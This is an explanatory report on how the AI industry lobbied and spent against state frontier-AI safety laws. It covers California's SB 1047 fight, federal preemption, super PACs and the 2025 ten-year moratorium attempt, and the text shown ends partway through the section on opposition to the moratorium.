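# Industry political spending against state AI safety laws after the SB 1047 fight

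## SB 1047, state and federal power, and how outside money enters US elections

In the United States, safety laws for the most capable artificial intelligence systems have so far come from the states, especially California and New York. Congress has debated the subject repeatedly but has not set duties of its own. Parts of the AI industry have opposed the state laws, at first by lobbying against particular bills, later by asking Congress and the White House to override state law, and from August 2025 by funding election committees that work against the laws' sponsors. A rival set of committees, which also gets much of its money from the industry, backs candidates who want stricter rules.

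The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. "Most capable" is too vague for a court to apply, so most proposals since 2024 instead set a threshold based on the number of computing operations used to train the model, usually 10^26.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senate Bill 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the legislature in the last days of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or who substantially retrained such a model at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown"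 of training and of every copy of the model under its control. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From January 2026 an outside auditor had to check compliance every year. Only the state's Attorney General could sue, apart from employees who suffered retaliation for speaking up. He could seek a court order over any violation, but the main fines applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after much of the industry had campaigned for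 a veto.

Newsom did not object to state regulation as such. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and so might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models did the damage. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Wiener's bill also left room for Congress, with a clause providing that the chapter would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it.

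### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service (2023) primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where a statute names the state laws it overrides, from implied preemption, where courts infer the override from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts can find implied preemption when a state law makes it impossible to comply with a federal rule, or when federal regulation already fills the whole field, as it does in nuclear safety. For both kinds of preemption, courts look for what Congress intended, mainly in the words of the statute. Much of the fighting over AI bills therefore concerns single phrases, and opponents of preemption negotiate for savings clauses,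 which protect listed kinds of state law.

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer that does business there to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer follows it.

If Congress passed a moratorium barring states from enforcing AI rules for, say, ten years, the developer could drop both the plan and the audit. No federal requirement would replace them, and the state would regain its power only when the ten years ran out. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the moratorium the Senate rejected that year would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing".

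A federal ban on state AI laws also has a legal weakness if it comes with no federal rules. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), by Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviews a century of disputes over federal preemption of state law. It notes a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. That scheme can be light. In 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting back its own rules on the same subjects.

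With ceiling preemption, Congress sets a federal rule and bars states from going beyond it. If the federal rule requires a published safety plan but no audit, a state can no longer enforce its own audit requirement, but federal law still requires the plan. The statute determines who enforces the federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that Congress let states enforce the national food-label rules but not change them.

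Floor preemption imposes the same federal duty to publish a plan but leaves stricter state laws in force, including the audit requirement. Developers in a neighbouring state that had required only a one-page summary must now publish the full plan. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives as the standard example the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and permits stricter ones.

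Companies that complain of a "patchwork" of differing state AI rules want a federal ceiling, because a floor would still let the rules differ. How much the public loses under a ceiling depends on how strict it is. A ceiling that required plans, audits and government testing would be stricter than the hypothetical state rule, while one that required only a paragraph on a website would remove most of that rule's protections. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard.

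### Why it takes Congress, and usually 60 senators

An executive order instructs federal officials and generally cannot override a state statute (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). Federal agencies can issue regulations that do, but only with authority from Congress. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the workers' rights group Better Balance, quotes the Supreme Court's remark that without that authority an agency "literally has no power to act". Within limits, an administration can also withhold grants from states whose laws it dislikes. This may pressure a state into repealing its law, but the law stays in force until then. The administration can also sue, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours action by Congress, a lawsuit deals with one state law at a time and the plaintiff has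 to prove that law unconstitutional.

The House of Representatives can pass a bill by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats in late 2025, so by Bullock's count they would have needed seven Democrats to pass a preemption law. The main way to avoid the filibuster is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but only on matters of federal spending and revenue. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium tried to use it.

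The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule that a majority could abolish. President Trump wanted Republicans to do so to pass a voter ID bill, as Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August. The majority leader, John Thune, refused, and the rule survived that Congress, according to Cole, in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. Its future now depends on the Democrats, who take over both chambers in January 2027. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said on 1 December 2026 that his caucus would discuss the filibuster "at great length", as quoted in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026) by RedState, a partisan conservative outlet. Even if the Senate abolished the rule, the president could still veto bills, and only a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override a veto.

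While the threshold stands, a preemption bill that takes the ordinary route needs votes from senators of the other party. They have little reason to support a bare ban on state laws, so the bill probably has to offer them federal duties that they want. Bullock reached roughly this conclusion in November 2025. He also thought the most likely result was no law, because there might be no deal acceptable to both parties, the industry and its critics.

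### Super PACs, independent expenditures and 501(c)(4) groups

Federal law caps what a donor may give to a candidate, but not what a donor may give to a group that spends independently of candidates. For example, Massoglia (2025) reports in *Money in Politics Roundup* that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, gave $3,300 to each of two Republican senators in October 2024, the most the law then allowed. In January 2025, another company he had co-founded gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

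A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and spend without limit, if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts held that limits on independent political spending violated the right to free speech. Most of their spending goes to independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings or canvassing that call for the election or defeat of a named candidate, without that candidate's involvement. A super PAC must report these to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), within a day or two once they pass a modest sum, and must periodically list its donors. It can choose the subject of its advertisements, so a committee whose donors care only about AI policy may attack a candidate over immigration or taxes if it thinks that will work better.

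A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that promotes social welfare. It may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as politics is not its main activity. It must report its independent expenditures but usually not its donors. It may also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not the people who funded it. Massoglia put 2024 election spending by groups that hide their donors at a record $1.9 billion. Both camps in the AI fight pair super PACs with a nonprofit of this kind, so totals from public filings are a minimum for their spending.

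Federal enforcement is also weak. The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to act on most matters, but when Massoglia wrote in October 2025, it had only two and had lacked a quorum since May. State legislative and gubernatorial elections follow each state's own rules, which differ widely. Virginia, for example, sets no limit on contributions to candidates.

Cryptocurrency companies had already shown what a single industry could do with these tools. According to Massoglia, in 2024 they spent $40 million to help elect a Republican senator in Ohio and $10 million each on Democrats in Michigan and Arizona. Senate races in contested states are expensive, and the same money has more effect in less expensive races.

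Most seats in the House and in state legislatures are safe, meaning one party's nominee almost always wins in November. That party's primary, where few people vote, effectively decides who holds the seat. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters in November and 60,000 in the primary, an outside group with $2 million could spend about $33 per primary voter but less than $7 per general election voter. Most November voters choose by party, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, and many primary voters know little about any of them. If four candidates divide the vote, a shift of two or three thousand voters can settle the result. A group may also hope that legislators in other districts will notice what happened to a colleague who sponsored a bill. The spending can backfire, because in a small race the local press can make the outside money the main story and make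 the target better known.

### What would count as a federal rule

A binding frontier rule is a duty that a statute places on frontier developers and that someone can enforce by penalty, court order or lawsuit. SB 1047 would have created several at the state level. Even a law that only required developers to publish one document a year, with a fine for failing to do so, would create one. A company's public promise to test its models does not count, and neither does a statute that only stops states from acting.

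The history of older technologies offers some support for each of three views, that the spending against state laws made a federal rule of this kind less likely, that it made one more likely, and that it changed only the rule's content. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress tends to act when people who want regulation can bargain with an industry that fears a growing number of state rules more than a single national one. Car makers fought California's first limits on exhaust emissions in the early 1960s, and began to ask for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits. If federal rules come about this way, spending that keeps states from legislating removes the industry's reason to bargain. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the widely feared conflict among state AI laws had not arrived, though they also thought the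 case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models.

The 60-vote threshold supports the opposite guess. An industry that wants a federal ceiling on state rules needs Congress to pass a bill, and may have to accept duties in it that Congress would not otherwise have written. Or Congress may, as it did with Vermont's food labels, enact a federal rule that binds but requires less than the state laws it replaces. Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2024 without the money, so the evidence has to come from narrower comparisons, chiefly between the bills legislators wrote before and after the committees appeared, and between the candidates the committees attacked and those they left alone.

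## The 2024 campaign against SB 1047

Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 to collect comments and introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The first opponents were trade associations. On 11 March, the Chamber of Progress (2024), which represents technology companies, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. In an April bulletin, the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, called AI safety a federal matter (CalChamber, 2024). The state Senate still passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024).

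### The opposition grows

Investors joined the campaign in June. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill that more than 140 founders signed. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said it had come together in under 48 hours, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, set up a website against the bill, where it warned that China would take the lead in AI and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

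Large developers also wrote to legislators. Meta said the bill would deter innovation in California, and Google said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, opposed the bill as well.

In August, several California Democrats in Congress joined the opposition. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and Wiener (2024) replied four days later that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) wrote to Newsom, urging him to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House,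 then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Industry opponents quickly cited these statements. OpenAI quoted Lofgren and mentioned Pelosi in its own letter, CalChamber quoted Pelosi, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna. The journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of the campaign, traces part of this chain in *Lies and deception*. The citations show that the opponents read one another, but don't prove that anyone coordinated them. Democratic opposition must still have been useful in a state where Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers.

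The cost of the campaign is unknown. California's lobbying filings give each employer's total spending for the quarter and list the bills it lobbied on, but do not show how much it spent on each bill.

### Prison, liability and start-ups

The charge that developers could go to prison probably alarmed founders most. The June text required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator claimed in its letter that they "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024) called this categorically false in a public reply on 1 July. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify.

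A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) granted that he was "generally correct" about perjury and made a reasonable objection to the sworn certificates, much narrower than the claim in the founders' letter. It argued that company officers would have to swear to the nature and magnitude of harms that nobody knew how to measure. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and the state would then learn very little from the certificates.

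Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety work and a catastrophe had followed. But three weeks later the AI developer Anthropic, which sympathised with the bill's aims, said that the bill as it then stood let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic was probably right, since Wiener later accepted an amendment that removed most such penalties.

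Wiener repeatedly answered complaints about start-ups by saying that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised more than that, but the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to the money a company had raised. The firm's objection about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose, was stronger. Under the July 2024 text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a developer with duties of their own, whatever the work cost. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's two thresholds roughly imply, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less each year as computing became cheaper.

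The firm then weakened this argument by counting three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. Its figures were for whole training runs, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that the bill, like California's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz found no such condition in the text. It concluded both that developers could escape the law by moving and that the law unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, two claims that are hard to reconcile. Lofgren (2024) described a more likely response, that companies would stay but not release some models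 in California, as Meta had just done with one model in Europe.

### Open-weight models

Wiener had the most trouble answering the objection about open-weight models, usually called "open source" in this debate. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Smaller companies and university researchers rely on these models because they cannot afford to train their own.

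Lofgren feared that developers would stop publishing weights if the law made them responsible for what others did with a model. She also thought that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, and that he had amended the bill to say so. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the text still set this limit only for modified versions. The final text applied the limit to unmodified versions too.

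On liability, he answered that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. That is true, but the bill also added a duty that the state could enforce. Developers that publish their models' weights would have found this duty harder to meet, because they cannot withdraw a model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it and so must take all their precautions before release.

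Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the largest models are likely to become. Lofgren accepted that the risks might one day justify such precautions but thought the evidence was against them. She cited a federal report of July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. A group of researchers who opposed the bill went further and called AI risk forecasting unscientific, in a statement that CalChamber (2024) publicised. Anthropic, by contrast, expected a potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years.

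### What the August amendments changed

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed, but did not support it as it stood. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety plan and to punish lies about it, but to let each company decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the plan would help to decide whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that its own policy, after months of drafting, had proved full of ambiguities at its first product launch.

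Wiener accepted many of these changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A week later, a business coalition sent Assembly members CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which still urged them to vote no, and Anthropic (2024) gave Newsom a more favourable but still critical assessment.

| Objection | Change on 15 August | What critics still disliked |
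|---|---|---|
| Perjury penalty for false certificates | Removed | Little; CalChamber acknowledged the change |
| Fines before any harm | Fines mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | The Attorney General could still seek a court order over any violation (Anthropic) |
| A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main tasks moved to an existing agency | The agency could issue binding rules for auditors (Anthropic) |
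| Duties on those who adapt someone else's model | No duties below $10 million of fine-tuning | The original developer might still be liable for what others built (CalChamber) |
| The vague standard of "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual test in tort law | No clarity on whether a release is reasonable if some risk remains (CalChamber) |
| Coverage by computing power and cost | None | Cheaper models could be as dangerous and go unchecked (CalChamber) |

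The amendments also partly addressed the liability problem. A developer would be liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", and not for harm that an attacker could have done just as easily without the model. CalChamber was still not satisfied, and compared the bill to a law that made an engine designer pay for any dangerous car later built around the engine. Anthropic had rejected this kind of comparison in July, arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

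Anthropic judged the new version about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal. Wiener had kept several provisions Anthropic wanted removed, including a requirement that cloud companies collect information about large customers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. On 21 August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. This helped Wiener but fell short of an endorsement. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had worried too late about burdens that did nothing for safety.

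The new limits on fines weakened the bill by making it harder for a regulator to penalise a developer for neglecting its safety plan before a disaster happened. In return Wiener got Anthropic's qualified approval, but no other major developer changed sides. CalChamber explained why when it wrote that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill, because it regulated the technology itself, and at the state level.

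### OpenAI and the case for leaving it to Congress

On the same day as Anthropic's letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener and sent a copy to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that rules for frontier models should be federal because the dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. It said that federal agencies had the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute it. It also argued that one set of federal policies would serve American companies better than "a patchwork of state laws". Kwon suggested that states instead deal with biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

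Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was mostly true. Kwon named the safety plans and the Attorney General's powers, but he objected to putting them in state law and did not claim that any of the duties would be unworkable. Only withdrawing the bill would have met his objection.

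The argument for leaving regulation to the federal government was weak because there was no federal rule to defer to. Kwon cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments and three bills in Congress, which he described as dealing with support for the government's AI Safety Institute, access to research computing, and AI education. None of these was a binding rule for frontier AI, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best handled in Washington but doubted that Congress would act in time, and so far it has been right.

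Two of the House Democrats pressed the federal argument even after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they praised the new requirement to publish safety plans. They still opposed the bill, mainly because they thought the science of testing AI systems was too immature to support such a law. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that states should defer to Congress on this subject. Given that record, they can hardly have objected to state power on principle. One of their factual complaints was weaker. Lofgren had written that the bill made companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The campaign for the bill answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require this and that federal guidance had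 come out in July.

### Supporters, votes and the veto

The bill's most prominent supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, gave the bill cautious support. Some smaller technology companies and labour groups had backed it since the spring, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

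The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August. Wiener's office gave the vote as 49–15, while the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9, perhaps because some members added their votes after the first count. The Senate approved the amended text the next day.

On the day of the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill, among them the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The National Venture Capital Association made the same request in a letter on 12 September (NVCA, 2024). Later that month, Newsom told a conference hosted by the software company Salesforce that California should lead on AI while Congress did nothing, but that this bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", CBS News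 reported.

Newsom's veto message of 29 September adopted some of the industry's arguments and rejected others. His complaint about size thresholds was almost the same as CalChamber's. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one, which resembles the industry's preference for regulating uses over models. His call for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing was close to Lofgren and Eshoo's position.

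In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-weight models, start-ups or liability, on which opponents had spent most of their effort. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who said that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with enforceable consequences for bad actors. If he meant all this, the obvious remedy for his complaint that the bill covered only the largest models was a law that covered smaller ones too, which hardly any of the companies asking for a veto wanted.

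Some supporters concluded that Newsom did not mean his objection that the bill was too narrow. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that explanation and thought a political calculation after heavy lobbying was more likely. Some evidence supports this view. Newsom had signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia that August, according to KQED, and SB 53, the successor law he signed a year after the veto, also picked out models by computing power. But he had already warned against overdoing regulation when reporters asked him about the bill in May, before the campaign peaked that summer. The public record shows that he heard the industry's case and adopted part of it, but not that lobbying changed his mind.

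### What carried over into 2025

After the veto, Newsom sought recommendations from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose criticism of the bill Pelosi had cited. Their recommendations became the basis of SB 53, which many of the 2024 opponents also opposed. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while CalChamber and TechNet, another trade association, opposed it unless amended, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy Committee. Anthropic supported it. Some opponents had softened their position, but SB 53 was also a milder bill, focused on transparency.

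The later funding also had ties to the 2024 campaign. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, the super PAC network launched in August 2025. The 2024 letters list executives and lawyers but not the campaign consultants behind them, so they don't show whether the same consultants worked on both efforts.

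Of the arguments against SB 1047, the one for federal rules lasted best, although Newsom had rejected it. In 2024 these companies asked California to leave frontier safety to Congress, and by May 2025 members of Congress were proposing to stop every state from regulating it. The veto plausibly pushed the companies towards Congress and then into elections, though this is an inference. They had lost by wide margins in both chambers, and the governor who saved them had promised to regulate them another way.

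## May to July 2025: the attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years

Less than eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, House Republicans proposed barring every state from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace the state laws.

### The House bill

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman told Cruz he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

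That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ban to its part of the budget reconciliation bill, the package of tax and spending cuts that President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws meant to speed up the use of AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

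Reconciliation suited the ban's supporters because it let the Senate pass the bill without Democratic votes. The bill also contained tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, so a Republican who voted against it to stop the AI provision would have been voting against the tax cuts too.

The House never voted on the ban by itself. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove it in the Rules Committee and lost, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The committee's majority then recommended a closed rule, which would bar amendments on the floor (*House Report 119-113*). Shortly before the House vote, the bill's drafters limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal penalties, so that states could still prosecute people for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The bill passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

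### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

The parliamentarian, who advises senators on their rules, was likely to find that a ban on state laws did not belong in a reconciliation bill because it neither spends nor raises federal money. Cruz therefore linked the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet access. His committee released its text on 5 June, dropping the House exemption for criminal penalties.

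Analysts disagreed about whether a state could escape the ban by giving up the money. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treated the Senate version as a condition on funding. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said that the first Senate text mentioned the programme only in passing and would have bound every state, including any that gave up the money.

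After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban to the money more explicitly, but it remained unclear how much a state could lose. The bill added $500 million to a programme that already had about $42.5 billion. Divided equally among fifty states, the new money was $10 million each, which California could have gone without to keep its AI laws, while the whole programme was about $850 million each. IAPP reported that the parliamentarian asked Cruz's committee which sum it meant. Alvarez thought the revised text probably put the full amount at risk.

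### Which laws the text would have voided

The text of the ban barred states from enforcing any law that regulated AI, whether new or already passed. But supporters described it as a pause on new laws, including Alliance for the Future (2025), which lobbied the Senate to keep the House language. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* similarly claims that laws already in effect would stand.

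Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Haykel examined sixteen laws in detail and judged that the ban would likely block six, might block eight and was unlikely to block two. Eight of the sixteen appear below.

| State law | What it does | Haykel's estimate |
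|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Makes developers and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Likely void |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and makes them tell workers when they use it | Likely void |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Makes companies disclose, in some cases, that a consumer is dealing with AI | Likely void |
| California AB 2013 | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Likely void |
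| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Protects people's voices and likenesses from AI copies | Possibly void |
| New York's law on addictive feeds | Restricts algorithmic feeds for minors | Possibly void |
| Texas Data Privacy and Security Act | Lets people opt out of some automated profiling | Possibly void |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 | Restricts how state agencies use AI | Unlikely |

The definitions caused most of the uncertainty. An automated decision system included any computation derived from statistics or machine learning that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That could describe a social media feed or a credit score. Steve Elkins, the Democrat who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought the ban would suspend its profiling rules, even though they never mention artificial intelligence. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had worked on a privacy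 bill there, thought existing privacy laws would survive. Companies or states would probably have had to settle such questions in court, and Alvarez noted that the text let private parties sue.

The ban much more clearly covered frontier safety laws. Haykel concluded that both versions would stop states from imposing design, documentation or performance requirements on the most advanced models, and named SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety bill, as examples. Neither the exception for general laws nor the one for criminal penalties would have applied to a statute like SB 1047, which was written specifically for AI and relied on civil fines. No state had a frontier safety law in force in mid-2025, but the ban would have stopped states from enforcing any they passed in the next ten years, including SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

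Ben Rossen, OpenAI's lawyer for AI policy, told a conference that some of the thousand or so state bills dealt with fundamental national security questions, and that a patchwork of state rules for frontier AI "would also be really damaging". He called the differing state privacy laws "manageable" because they had become more alike.

### The case for a single national rule

The most common argument was about compliance costs. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that companies operating nationwide have to follow the most restrictive state's law everywhere. If he is right, such a company needs only one set of practices, and its costs depend more on how strict that law is than on how many laws there are. The number of laws matters most when they contradict each other or when each state requires its own paperwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA),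 a trade group, warned that a company might have to leave one state to comply with another's law, but gave no example of two enacted laws that would force this choice.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the moratorium would mainly help small companies because they cannot afford lawyers in every state. Haykel accepted that a single rule could save small firms from high costs, and Alvarez wrote that their worries might have some basis, though she thought large companies would gain at least as much. The argument is weak against frontier laws such as SB 1047, whose cost thresholds spared most small developers.

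Supporters also warned, mostly in general terms, that differing state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. CCIA mentioned the race with China in its case for preemption but did not estimate how much state laws affected it.

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over the sale of AI systems across state lines. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber told a House subcommittee on 21 May that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union had adopted an AI Act the year before, with duties for the developers of the largest models. Its members gave up some of their freedom to legislate in return for this common law. The moratorium's supporters offered the American states no such law.

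### How CCIA reached $600 billion

CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Five months after the moratorium failed, it published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). In the paper, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Of that, $39 billion would come from lower prices from federal contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

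For the contractors, Wagener assumed that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that preemption would raise its use by 20%. He multiplied these to get a 3% gain and applied it to $1.3 trillion of professional services that the government might buy over ten years. He also assumed that contractors would pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), an analysis from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, forecasts that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035, which would be about $660 billion that year and less in earlier years. To estimate the tax revenue, Wagener multiplied the extra output forecast for each year by 17.3%, the average share of output that the federal government collects, and added up the results.

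Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy that uses AI and one that does not, but Wagener mistakenly counted all of it as a benefit of preemption. His estimate is right only if AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036 while state laws remained in force, but he claimed only that they would slow its adoption. If state laws reduced AI's gains by a tenth, the lost tax revenue would be about $56 billion. Arnon's own, very preliminary estimate was that AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, two-thirds of what CCIA credited to preemption alone.

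CCIA had published a smaller figure while the moratorium was before Congress. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), released on 27 May, Wagener estimated savings of up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue, and argued that official estimates of the bill's cost should include them. The tax part had nearly tripled by November because he had changed his forecast of AI's effect on growth and the way he added it up, though he had no new evidence about the effect of state laws. In May he had counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, but in November he used a yearly gain that grew from $47 billion to $659 billion. The figure was still part of the debate a year later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) warned that it rested on CCIA's own assumptions.

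### The case against the moratorium

Opponents mainly objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Some Republicans agreed, including Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas state representative, who said Congress was "quite a ways away" from anything that would protect his constituents.

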